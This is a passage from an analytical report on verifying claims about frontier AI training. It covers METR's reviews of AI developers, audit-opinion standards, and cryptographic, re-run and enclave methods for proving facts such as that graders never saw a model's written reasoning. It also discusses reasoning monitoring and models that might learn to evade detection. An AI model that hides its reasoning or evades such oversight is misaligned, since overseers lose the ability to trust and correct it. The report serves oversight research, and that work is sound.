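Other objections were settled privately. METR marked some of them "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that METR was satisfied but often not why. Readers who trust METR's judgment can accept this, but those who want to test that judgment don't have the information they need.

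By asking questions, even a skilled auditor can learn only what someone at the company knows or can find. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Its review came out about a month before Anthropic disclosed the larger of its two grading errors, which had also affected Opus 4.6. If the error was as common in that model as in Mythos Preview, checking a few dozen randomly chosen reward inputs would probably have revealed it.

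### Who decides what METR can publish

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's entire Opus 4.6 review but didn't use it. After Anthropic checked the review for confidential information, METR made only one change, rewording a minor objection to reveal less about the changes in training. METR was also free throughout to tell people it was doing the review, so outsiders could have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication. METR says that in future it wants companies to have the right only to remove sensitive information.

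An unused veto can still affect what an auditor writes, because the auditor knows the veto exists. METR's willingness to criticise is some evidence that this effect has been small. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on automated research and development, and wrote that the analysis there did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR got better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published that same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could release. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned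 publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The companies also gave METR some information about how they had built the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the information on architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through long series of steps without writing them down. That makes written reasoning worth monitoring. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The word "intentionally" is fair to the companies, but it means the statement doesn't rule out the kind of accident that Anthropic and OpenAI both had.

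METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and admits that this was subjective. It also removed some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions.

Readers can learn from this sentence that the companies did not redact important facts METR knew, but not whether the companies had shown METR everything important. For example, a company that withheld its reward inputs from METR would have had nothing about them to redact.

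Any company could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn after METR found a serious problem, the public report could have looked the same. Readers can therefore draw conclusions about the four companies that stayed, but they can't infer anything from another company's absence.

METR worked under worse terms in its next evaluation for OpenAI, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided updated answers to the main claims in the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report, but METR's public summary does not give those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block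 any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

| Review | Information about training | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the text |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Checklist answers, unredacted report, replies to follow-up questions | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
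| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, replies to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto the review |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Facts about architecture, statements about the reasoning | Each company approved the release of its own facts, but not the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Updated questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |

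METR has reviewed the same companies repeatedly. It carried out a second industry-wide exercise from August to October 2026. On 22 September it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, and it then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Repeated reviews let readers compare METR's conclusions one year with the company's disclosures the next, and a company that misled METR would have to keep its story consistent from one review to the next.

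### Independence from money and from goodwill

METR is more financially independent than most auditors. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research. In August 2026 METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill.

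METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

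It is good practice for an auditor to leave out claims it can't defend, but whether METR can defend a claim about training depends on what the company lets it see. If METR suspected that a grader had read a model's reasoning and the company refused to show it the reward inputs, METR would struggle to defend the suspicion and might never publish it, so the company would benefit from refusing.

METR's rules for keeping secrets can also make it harder for the public to learn what METR has not seen. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. It warns them about easy mistakes, such as confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, which gives away information by exclusion. These rules are sensible for casual conversation, and companies would share less without them. But readers of a published audit need to know what the auditor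 asked for and did not get.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

International Standard on Auditing 705 gives financial auditors standard wording for when they can't get enough evidence about part of a company's accounts. If the possible errors are large enough to influence readers but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If the errors could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, declining to give any opinion on them.

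If a retailer won't let the auditor count the stock in one of its ten warehouses, the auditor might give a qualified opinion that covers everything except that stock. If the retailer withheld most of its sales records, the auditor would probably have to issue a disclaimer of opinion. In both cases the report must explain the reason under a separate heading, so readers know what was missing.

If managers refuse to provide evidence, the standard requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction, raise it with the people who oversee them if they won't, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the gap in evidence is serious enough, the auditor may have to resign. Under a related standard, the managers' signed representations are not enough evidence on their own.

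An AI auditor could borrow this wording for the claim that no reward function received a model's written reasoning. A qualified opinion might read:

> We inspected 3,000 randomly chosen reward inputs from each stage of reinforcement learning except the last, and none contained the model's written reasoning. The developer refused us access to the last stage. Except for the possible effects of that stage, we believe that reward functions received the reasoning in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes.

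And a disclaimer might read:

> The developer showed us its policy against grading the model's written reasoning and signed a statement that it had followed the policy. It refused to let us inspect reward inputs or training logs. We could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion on whether any reward function received the reasoning, so we do not express one.

A disclaimer is not an accusation against the developer. OpenAI gave METR only a statement in answer to its question about training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a financial auditor in METR's position would probably have issued a disclaimer on that point. A careful reader can learn much the same thing from METR's note that it had assumed the answers were true, but a disclaimer would be harder to overlook and harder for a company to quote as an endorsement.

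Qualified opinions work better for financial accounts than for claims that something never happened. If the stock in one warehouse is worthless, the figures for the other nine are still right. But a single faulty stage would make the claim "no reward function received the reasoning" false, and a fault in the last stage could greatly affect the finished model. The auditor would have to decide whether a stage missing from the audit might matter enough to require a disclaimer of opinion. Developers could make this easier by making a separate claim for each stage, so that a gap in one doesn't undermine the others.

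Companies listed on US stock markets have a strong reason to let their auditors see everything, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept annual accounts if the auditor declines to give an opinion or qualifies it because evidence is missing. If an auditor did either after examining an AI developer's training, the developer would suffer only damage to its reputation.

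### Whether confidential access can give others good reason to believe

The argument's fourth premise, that telling an auditor in confidence does not give everyone else good reason to believe, is too strong. METR's review of Opus 4.6 relied on facts that readers never saw, yet it gave them good reason to doubt a claim about training. They could believe METR partly because Anthropic could have blocked the review but let the criticism through.

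It is harder to reassure readers this way. A company has no reason to block good news, so readers learn little when it lets METR publish some. They have to rely on what METR checked. In its published reviews, METR bases the claim that written reasoning was not graded mainly on what the companies told it, so the premise is roughly true of that claim today. But the main obstacle is that METR has not inspected the reward inputs, and a company could let it inspect them in confidence.

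METR's newer proposals make this kind of inspection more important. Its recommended method for assessing the risk of losing control of AI includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that settling the question takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, so a traditional evaluation before release cannot do it. An auditor would want to know what the developer penalised after each incident and whether the graders could read the model's reasoning. The best evidence for both is in the reward code and the training logs.

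## Proving facts about training with zero-knowledge proofs

Readers of a METR review have to trust METR, and METR often has to trust the developer. A zero-knowledge proof could make much of this trust unnecessary, because anyone could check it without seeing the recipe. According to the last premise of the argument against assurance, developers can't prove facts about training this way. Cryptographers have built such proofs, but mostly for small models, and usually assuming that the training method is public.

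### Fixing a secret with a commitment

These proofs start with a commitment, a short value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the content from it, and binding, so that the developer can't later claim it was made from a different file.

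A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, combines a secret number m with a random number r:

commitment = remainder of gᵐ × hʳ after division by p

The numbers g, h and p are public. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, but in this example g is 2, h is 3 and p is 23. To commit to the secret 4 with the random number 2, the developer calculates 2⁴ × 3² = 144, divides it by 23 and publishes the remainder, 6. This doesn't reveal the secret, because every other possible secret also produces a 6 with some random number. For example, 5 produces a 6 with the random number 6.

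With numbers this small, a cheating developer could find one of those other combinations and later claim that the secret was 5, but no known computer could find one with numbers of realistic size.

The random number is essential when the secret is easy to guess. If a developer published a digital fingerprint of its data mixture without a random number, a rival could fingerprint every possible mixture and look for a match. At a billion attempts per second, trying all 4.3 trillion ways to mix ten sources in whole percentages would take a little over an hour.

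### Checking a claim about a secret

Pedersen commitments also allow simple proofs. Suppose a developer bought 4 sets of training tasks from one supplier and 3 from another, and wants to prove that it bought 7 without revealing the split. It commits to the 4 as before, which gives 6. It commits to the 3 with the random number 4, which gives 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 and a remainder of 4. Anyone can multiply the two commitments, 6 and 4, to get 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. The developer then reveals the total, 7, and the sum of its random numbers, 6. Since 2⁷ × 3⁶ also leaves a remainder of 1, the total is consistent with the commitments, and the split stays secret.

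This version would let a developer that bought 9 sets from each supplier, 18 in all, "prove" that it bought only 7, because in such small arithmetic 2¹⁸ and 2⁷ leave the same remainder. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, warn that a dishonest developer could exploit the same kind of wrap-around in proofs about machine learning. They prevent this by also proving that every number stays within its proper range.

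A zero-knowledge proof can handle much longer calculations, provided that someone can break them down into additions and multiplications. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) writes the statement to be proved as

C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x is the public input, y is the public result and w is the secret, which cryptographers call the witness. The developer proves that it knows a w that makes the equation true. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest developer can always convince an honest checker. It must also be sound, meaning that nobody has more than a negligible chance of proving a false statement. And it must reveal nothing about w beyond the truth of the statement.

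The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation, because a random combination of its steps is enough to expose a mistake. Suppose a calculation has three steps, and call the amount by which each one is wrong its error. Once the developer has committed to all its numbers, the checker picks a random number r and tests whether

error₁ + r × error₂ + r² × error₃ = 0

This holds for every r if all the steps are right, but for at most two values of r if even one step is wrong, and the checker may be choosing from about 2²⁵⁵ values. The developer must commit to its numbers before learning r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. As with the two suppliers, the commitments let the checker run the test without seeing the numbers.

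### What a proof of training states

Melissaris and colleagues give a standard definition of a proof of training. The public part consists of a training algorithm, a commitment to the dataset and a commitment to the model. The dataset, the model and the random numbers used in the commitments are the witness. The developer proves that it knows a dataset and a model that match the two commitments, and that

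model = Train(dataset)

Training also involves randomness, for example in the order of the data, so *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) adds this randomness to the witness. A developer could exploit this by training many times and keeping the run that suits it best. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by having the developer commit to one random number before the auditor supplies another. The two numbers together seed all the randomness in training, so neither side can steer it.

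### The cost of proving every step

A training step has three parts. As an example, suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1, and predicts y by multiplying x by the weight. The training example is x = 2 and y = 3, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- **Forward pass:** the prediction is 1 × 2 = 2, which is 1 too low.
- **Gradient:** the slope of the squared error is 2 × 2 × (2 − 3) = −4.
- **Update:** the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

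Proving these three lines is easy because they contain only additions, subtractions and multiplications. But a language model has billions of weights, and its developer repeats the step many thousands of times. AdamW, a popular update method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the proof has to cover those too.

Neural networks also use functions that don't reduce to additions and multiplications. One of the simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU by having the developer commit to each number's absolute value *a* and a sign *s*, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The input to ReLU is then a × (2s − 1) and the output is a × s. For an input of −3, *a* is 3 and *s* is 0, so the formulas give −3 and 0. The proof needs these extra values for every use of ReLU, in every layer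 and at every step.

Rounding causes another problem. Chips normally train models with floating-point numbers, and Melissaris and colleagues point out that the results can vary between machines. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so a developer has to scale and round every number, for example by storing 1.4 as 1,400. A developer that trained its model in floating-point arithmetic would have to allow for small differences in the proof or retrain the model.

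Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a system called Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, using 16 examples per training step. An early version of their paper gave a proving time of 22 minutes per step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, quote 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, from a later version. The developer does nearly all the work. Kaizen merges the proofs for all the steps into one file of less than 2 megabytes, which takes about a tenth of a second to check however long the training was.

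At 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 88.2 million seconds, or about 2.8 years. A model with 100 billion weights is 10,000 times larger than VGG-11. If the time grew in proportion, the proof would take about 28,000 years, even without counting the far larger amount of data that a language model processes in each step. Using more machines could shorten the time but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

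Training proofs can be faster than Kaizen's. Sun and colleagues had already reported less than one second per step for a different network with just over 10 million weights and 64 examples per step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take at most 28 hours. They used graphics chips and combined similar operations from different layers and steps into one proof. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the networks differed, but a gap of nearly a thousand times shows that the proof system's design greatly affects its speed. With both methods, the developer's work still grows in proportion to the number of steps, a drawback that Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) identify in proofs of the whole training process.

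Shamsabadi and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one training example. Developers achieve this by adding measured amounts of noise during training. Testers can show that a developer has exceeded its promised limit, but they can't show that it has stayed within the limit, because a better attack might always exist. In one earlier study, the best attack measured a privacy loss of 1.6 when the theoretical limit was 8, so it couldn't distinguish a true claim of 8 from a true claim of 2.

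The team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and proved a limit of 0.55, which means roughly that replacing one picture could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.7. Training with the proof took about 100 hours, and the auditor had to stay connected throughout. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had only 41,000 weights. The example is small, but it shows a real claim about the training process that an auditor could verify without seeing the data or the model.

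### Standard proofs assume a public recipe

These systems hide the training data and the weights but treat the training algorithm as public. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' system, the developer and the auditor agree on the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and loss function, and encode the whole procedure in "one single public circuit" (a calculation written as a fixed network of simple operations). *Holding Secrets Accountable* likewise defines a proof of training for a public algorithm "including hyperparameters". Sun and colleagues also assume that both sides know the network's structure, the learning rates and the number of steps.

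*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) gives the standard definition of a zero-knowledge proof, in which the developer and the checker both supply the same circuit, and only the developer supplies the secret input. A checker who didn't know the circuit wouldn't know what the proof had established.

This suits a hospital that trains a well-known kind of model on patient records, because only the records are confidential. It suits OpenAI or Anthropic much less well, because they could keep their documents and demonstrations secret but would have to publish their settings, reward functions and order of stages. For the claim about written reasoning, the standard approach would be almost self-defeating, because the reward code would be part of the public algorithm. Anyone could check whether the code received the reasoning, but rivals could read the code too.

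### Committing to the program as well

Cryptography does not require the training program to be public. A program is a file, so a developer can commit to it as it would to a dataset and move it into the witness. The public statement would then contain commitments to the program, the data and the finished model, plus a rule the program must obey. The developer would prove that the secret program obeys the rule and produces the model when run on the secret data.

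Hiding individual settings this way should take fairly little extra computation. In the one-weight example, the developer could also commit to the learning rate of 0.1 and prove that it was the same at every step without revealing it. Hiding the structure of the program is harder. The fastest proof systems get their speed because their designers know which operations come next and can group similar ones together. To conceal the order, a developer would need a public interpreter that can run any program, and would have to prove that the interpreter handled every instruction correctly. The amount of computation could still reveal roughly how long the program ran, unless the developer added dummy steps.

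The claim that no reward function received the model's written reasoning could take this form:

> We have published commitments to our training program, our training records and the final weights. Running the program on the records produces those weights. In every episode of reinforcement learning, we computed the score by applying a reward function to the task and the model's actions and answer, with the model's written reasoning removed. We committed to each reward function before we used it.

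The step that removes the reasoning would be public, and could be a few lines of code that delete everything between the reasoning's opening and closing markers. The reward functions could stay secret, and the proof wouldn't need to examine how they work, because a function can't react to text it never receives. The developer has to commit to the reward functions beforehand, because otherwise it could later write one that contained a stored copy of the reasoning.

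Soundness applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. If Anthropic had tried to prove this statement for Mythos Preview, the proof would have failed and Anthropic would have discovered its grading error.

But the proof would leave several questions open. A model might write part of its reasoning in its answer or in code comments, where the removal step would miss it. The statement also covers only what the reward functions received, so it wouldn't rule out other causes of misleading reasoning, such as how a developer selects demonstrations. And the proof couldn't show whether the committed records were complete, or whether the developer trained the model further after producing the final weights in the proof.

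A customer would also need to know that the model answering their questions is the one covered by the training proof. Cryptographers can prove that an answer came from a committed model, but in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked such proofs all the way from the training data to the answer. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model produces its own training examples. The proof would have to show that each example came from the model as it was at that point in training, and some examples are very long.

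A developer could avoid most of the computation by proving only that no recorded reward input contains the reasoning, because this requires comparing text, not computing gradients. However, the proof wouldn't show that the recorded inputs determined the scores, or that those scores trained the model.

The same approach could work for a data filter. A developer that filtered its data with a list of terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could commit to the list and the dataset, then prove that no document in the dataset contains two of the terms. Attackers wouldn't learn which terms the developer considers dangerous. But a developer could pass this test with a list of two harmless words, so an auditor would still have to read the list in confidence to judge whether it was good enough.

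### Proving a test result without revealing the weights

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving how well the finished model performs. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a kind of text, and which scores would be acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
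3. The auditor chooses the test passages and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the passages and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

The developer can't train the model on the test questions, because it has to commit to the weights before it sees them. It also can't swap in a safer model during the test, even though the auditor never sees the weights.

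For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the team reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on a passage of 512 tokens, and checking took less than half a second. Proving took 131 seconds for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. That is only about eight times as long as for the smallest model, which has 125 million weights, though the largest has 104 times as many. Committing to the weights takes longer, at 138 to 206 seconds for the first four models, but a developer can reuse the commitment for later tests.

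The team produced these figures by timing the main operations separately, on artificial numbers with the right dimensions, and adding up the times. They did not time complete proofs about real models. Some of the figures for other model sizes are interpolations. The tests also used short passages, and part of the work grows with the square of the length, so a reasoning transcript ten times as long would make that part 100 times larger.

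The method reaches this scale because it leaves out the gradients and updates. Although its name includes "proof of training", it proves what this report calls an outcome claim. A developer could train a model on stolen medical records, or grade its reasoning in every episode, and still produce a valid proof of its score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate isn't a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, including its width, which a developer may consider a trade secret.

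Proofs about outcomes could still help test some claims about the training process. For example, an auditor could use Banaei and colleagues' test of whether a model was trained on a collection of documents if the developer committed to the model and an earlier version of it, and proved the scores of both. With 87 matched pairs of documents, scoring all 174 on both versions takes 348 evaluations. For models of about the size Banaei and colleagues used, that would take four to six hours if each document fitted into 512 tokens. The auditor would still have to trust the developer about where the earlier version came from, since the proof covers only how it performs.

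### Proving that fine-tuning followed data rules

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that does cover the training steps. It reduces the computation needed by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts far fewer numbers than full training. The developer commits to the starting model and to a dataset in which each example is labelled with its source, licence and subject. For every step, the developer proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the gradient and the AdamW update were calculated correctly, within a stated margin for rounding.

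The developer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as using no more than 600 medical examples in each pass through the data. With a quota of zero, the developer would be claiming that it left a subject out. The proof doesn't reveal which examples the developer used.

The team reports 16.8 seconds of proving time per step with a smaller LoRA addition and 31.2 seconds with a larger one. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 or 87 hours. Merging the 10,000 proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four graphics chips, and checking the final proof took about 0.2 seconds. A measure of text-prediction error was 2% to 3% higher for the fine-tuned models than for models trained normally. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed immediately.

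These results are hard to assess because the paper doesn't name the language model the team fine-tuned or give its size. 16.8 seconds would be impressive for a model with 70 billion weights, but much less so for one with 100 million. The reported number of steps also doesn't match the size of the main dataset. With 200,000 examples and 64 per step, one pass should take about 3,100 steps, but the paper gives its results for a pass of 10,000.

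The paper is also unclear about how much of the recipe stays secret. It lists the training program, including the learning rate schedule, among the public inputs, but later says that only a digital fingerprint of the program becomes public. If only the fingerprint is public, the protocol would come close to proving facts about a hidden recipe. However, the fingerprint would need to include a random number, or a rival could try likely settings until one matched.

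Even if all the measurements are right, the quotas only work if the labels are accurate. A developer that labelled a document on nerve agents as general chemistry could meet a quota of zero for weapons and still train on the document. The proof also begins with a finished model and doesn't cover how the developer made it, so it couldn't show whether Moonshot's removal of hacking data extended to pretraining.

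| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkDL | Every training step | Just over 10 million | Under 1 second per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | A whole run of private training | 41,000 | About 100 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every fine-tuning step, and the data quotas | Not stated | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
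| zkLLMPoT | One test of the finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of the finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

None of these teams has proved the full training of a large language model, let alone with a secret program. The fifth premise is therefore true in practice for claims that depend on all of training, but the obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require, which has already varied enormously between designs. The premise is much weaker for narrower facts, such as whether a committed dataset contains certain terms, because a developer could prove them without proving any gradient computations.

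## Checking training from sealed logs, re-runs and secure hardware

A developer that lacks the computing power to prove every step of training can keep a detailed log and let someone repeat a few steps. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but outsiders then have to trust whoever repeats the steps, or the hardware that does it.

### Repeating part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training that a company had outsourced to computers it didn't control. The developer logs the hyperparameters and the order of the data, and regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with those in the log. By choosing segments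 at random, the verifier can check a long run without repeating all of it.

The weights rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. One measure is

error = distance between the logged and repeated weights ÷ average distance the weights moved

Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 1.000 and ends at 1.400 in the log and 1.402 in the repeat. The results differ by 0.002 and the weight moved 0.401 on average, so the error is 0.002 ÷ 0.401, or about 0.5%. If the developer had secretly added data, and repeating the segment without that data gave 1.300, the error would be 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 29%.

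Honest runs of the same training differ slightly because chips round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because it rounds down each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of chip split up long sums differently, and the gap between their results grows over thousands of training steps. A check that compares a re-run with the original therefore has to tolerate some difference, and a developer could hide a small change to the training within that tolerance.

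*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. Both sides calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which discards most of the discrepancies. But if the developer's chip gets 2.499 and the auditor's gets 2.501, rounding to whole numbers turns a tiny difference into a difference of 1. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

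With this log, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million weights, and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an auditor can repeat a GPU's calculations on an ordinary processor.

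Exact matches also make disputes easy to settle. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare fingerprints of the checkpoint halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. About 17 comparisons are enough to find the first mismatch among 100,000 checkpoints. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which few could afford for a large model.

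*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported that early logs could be forged because their designers had wrongly assumed that faking one would take at least as much computation as honest training.

### Checking which data the model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests of whether the data in a log really produced the model. They found that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

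memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

In an honest log, memorisation of a passage is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. In tests, checkpoints that a cheating developer had faked by blending two others didn't show this pattern.

The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the data then changes both, so the developer can't design data that steer the weights towards a result chosen in advance.

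Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 and on public models with up to a billion weights. The memorisation test can't find data that the developer added secretly, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. Repeating the segment of training where the data was added can expose it, but a verifier who repeats only a few segments could easily miss a modest addition elsewhere.

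The method has two other gaps that matter for safety. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces data during training and the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. Memorisation also appears weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but a developer can still change a model's behaviour a great deal at that point.

Newer schemes change when checking happens. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor checks individual steps during training to catch tampering early. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed for checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights fill 200 terabytes. After each pass through the data, the developer commits to that pass's checkpoints. A random number generated only after that commitment determines which segments to check, and the developer can then delete the other checkpoints.

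### The verifier needs the recipe

A verifier needs the data, code, hyperparameters and weights to re-run a segment of training. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep this material secret. Re-running is therefore a form of confidential access, and the public still has to trust the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

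A large developer's auditor could manage the computation needed to re-run a small part of training. For a model with 100 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, repeating 1% of pretraining takes about 9 × 10²² operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved per chip, that is about 74,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips.

A successful re-run shows that the log is accurate, but not that the recipe was safe. If an auditor had repeated the affected part of Mythos Preview's training, the weights would have matched, because the faulty grading code was part of the recipe. To find the fault, the auditor would still have had to inspect the reward inputs, though the match would have been good evidence that those inputs were the ones used in training.

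*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way for the verifier to check a log without learning the training procedure. A program on the developer's own machines signs a record of every step, with fingerprints of the weights and data. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, choosing each one only after the developer has committed to the result. On models with up to 2.02 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19% when the work was split between two GPUs. By the same arithmetic as for sampling reward inputs, cheating on 300 steps would go unnoticed about 5% of the time, and cheating on only five steps about 95% of the time.

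The verifier still needs the final weights, so the method suits open-weight models best. The log can also reveal part of the data mixture. The team's website compares the data fingerprints with known collections of text and shows which ones match and what share of the data they make up. This information would be very useful to a rival, so a secretive developer would have to restrict the log to an auditor.

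The method also assumes that the developer can't alter the signing program or forge its signatures. The program is ordinary software, disguised to make tampering difficult, but a dishonest developer controls the machine it runs on and has plenty of time to take the program apart.

### Letting a chip do the checking

A secure enclave, the technology in OpenMined's trials, protects the program with hardware instead. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the code it has loaded. The chip then signs a statement containing the measurement and the result with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. Anyone who has read the code can confirm that its fingerprint matches the measurement.

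People who can't read a secret training program can't tell from its measurement what the program does. A developer could solve this by publishing a short checking program and feeding it the secret recipe inside the enclave. The checker might re-run 100 random segments of the logged training, compare the weights and release one word, "match" or "mismatch". Outsiders would know exactly what the checker did without seeing the recipe.

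Early demonstrations were small. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) described a prototype that used security chips already found in most servers to link a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. It covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used Intel and NVIDIA hardware to sign fingerprints of the data, the operation and the resulting model. The team trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B this way, without having to reveal the data or the model to the verifier. Calculating and signing the fingerprints added less than 6% to GPT-2's training time and less than 2% to Llama's fine-tuning time. These figures leave out the time added by the secure enclave itself, because the team compared its system with an enclave that signed nothing.

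In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows training on larger models. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. On one machine with eight GPUs, training slowed by 13% for a model with 41 billion weights and by 11% for one with about 43 billion. The first model's training slowed by 24% when it used less precise 8-bit numbers. The delay came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

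A developer might accept a 13% slowdown, but eight GPUs are far fewer than the more than 100,000 that OpenAI said it used for GPT-6 Astra. Asad and Grunseid did not test training across several machines. They note that the enclave blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data must take a slower route through the main processor. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves coordinating enclaves on different machines to future work.

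Some safety claims don't require all of training to run in an enclave. For the claim about written reasoning, the developer could run only the grading there, along with the public step that removes the reasoning. Many graders would fit on a single machine, and Asad and Grunseid found that running a model in a well-configured enclave slowed it by only about 1% to 3%. The developer would still have to show that it used these scores, and no others, to train the model.

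The fifth premise is that developers can't prove facts about training without revealing the recipe. If evidence that depends on Intel and NVIDIA counts as proof, the premise is therefore already false for fine-tuning a modest-sized model, but it still holds in practice for the full training of a frontier model.

### What the signature depends on

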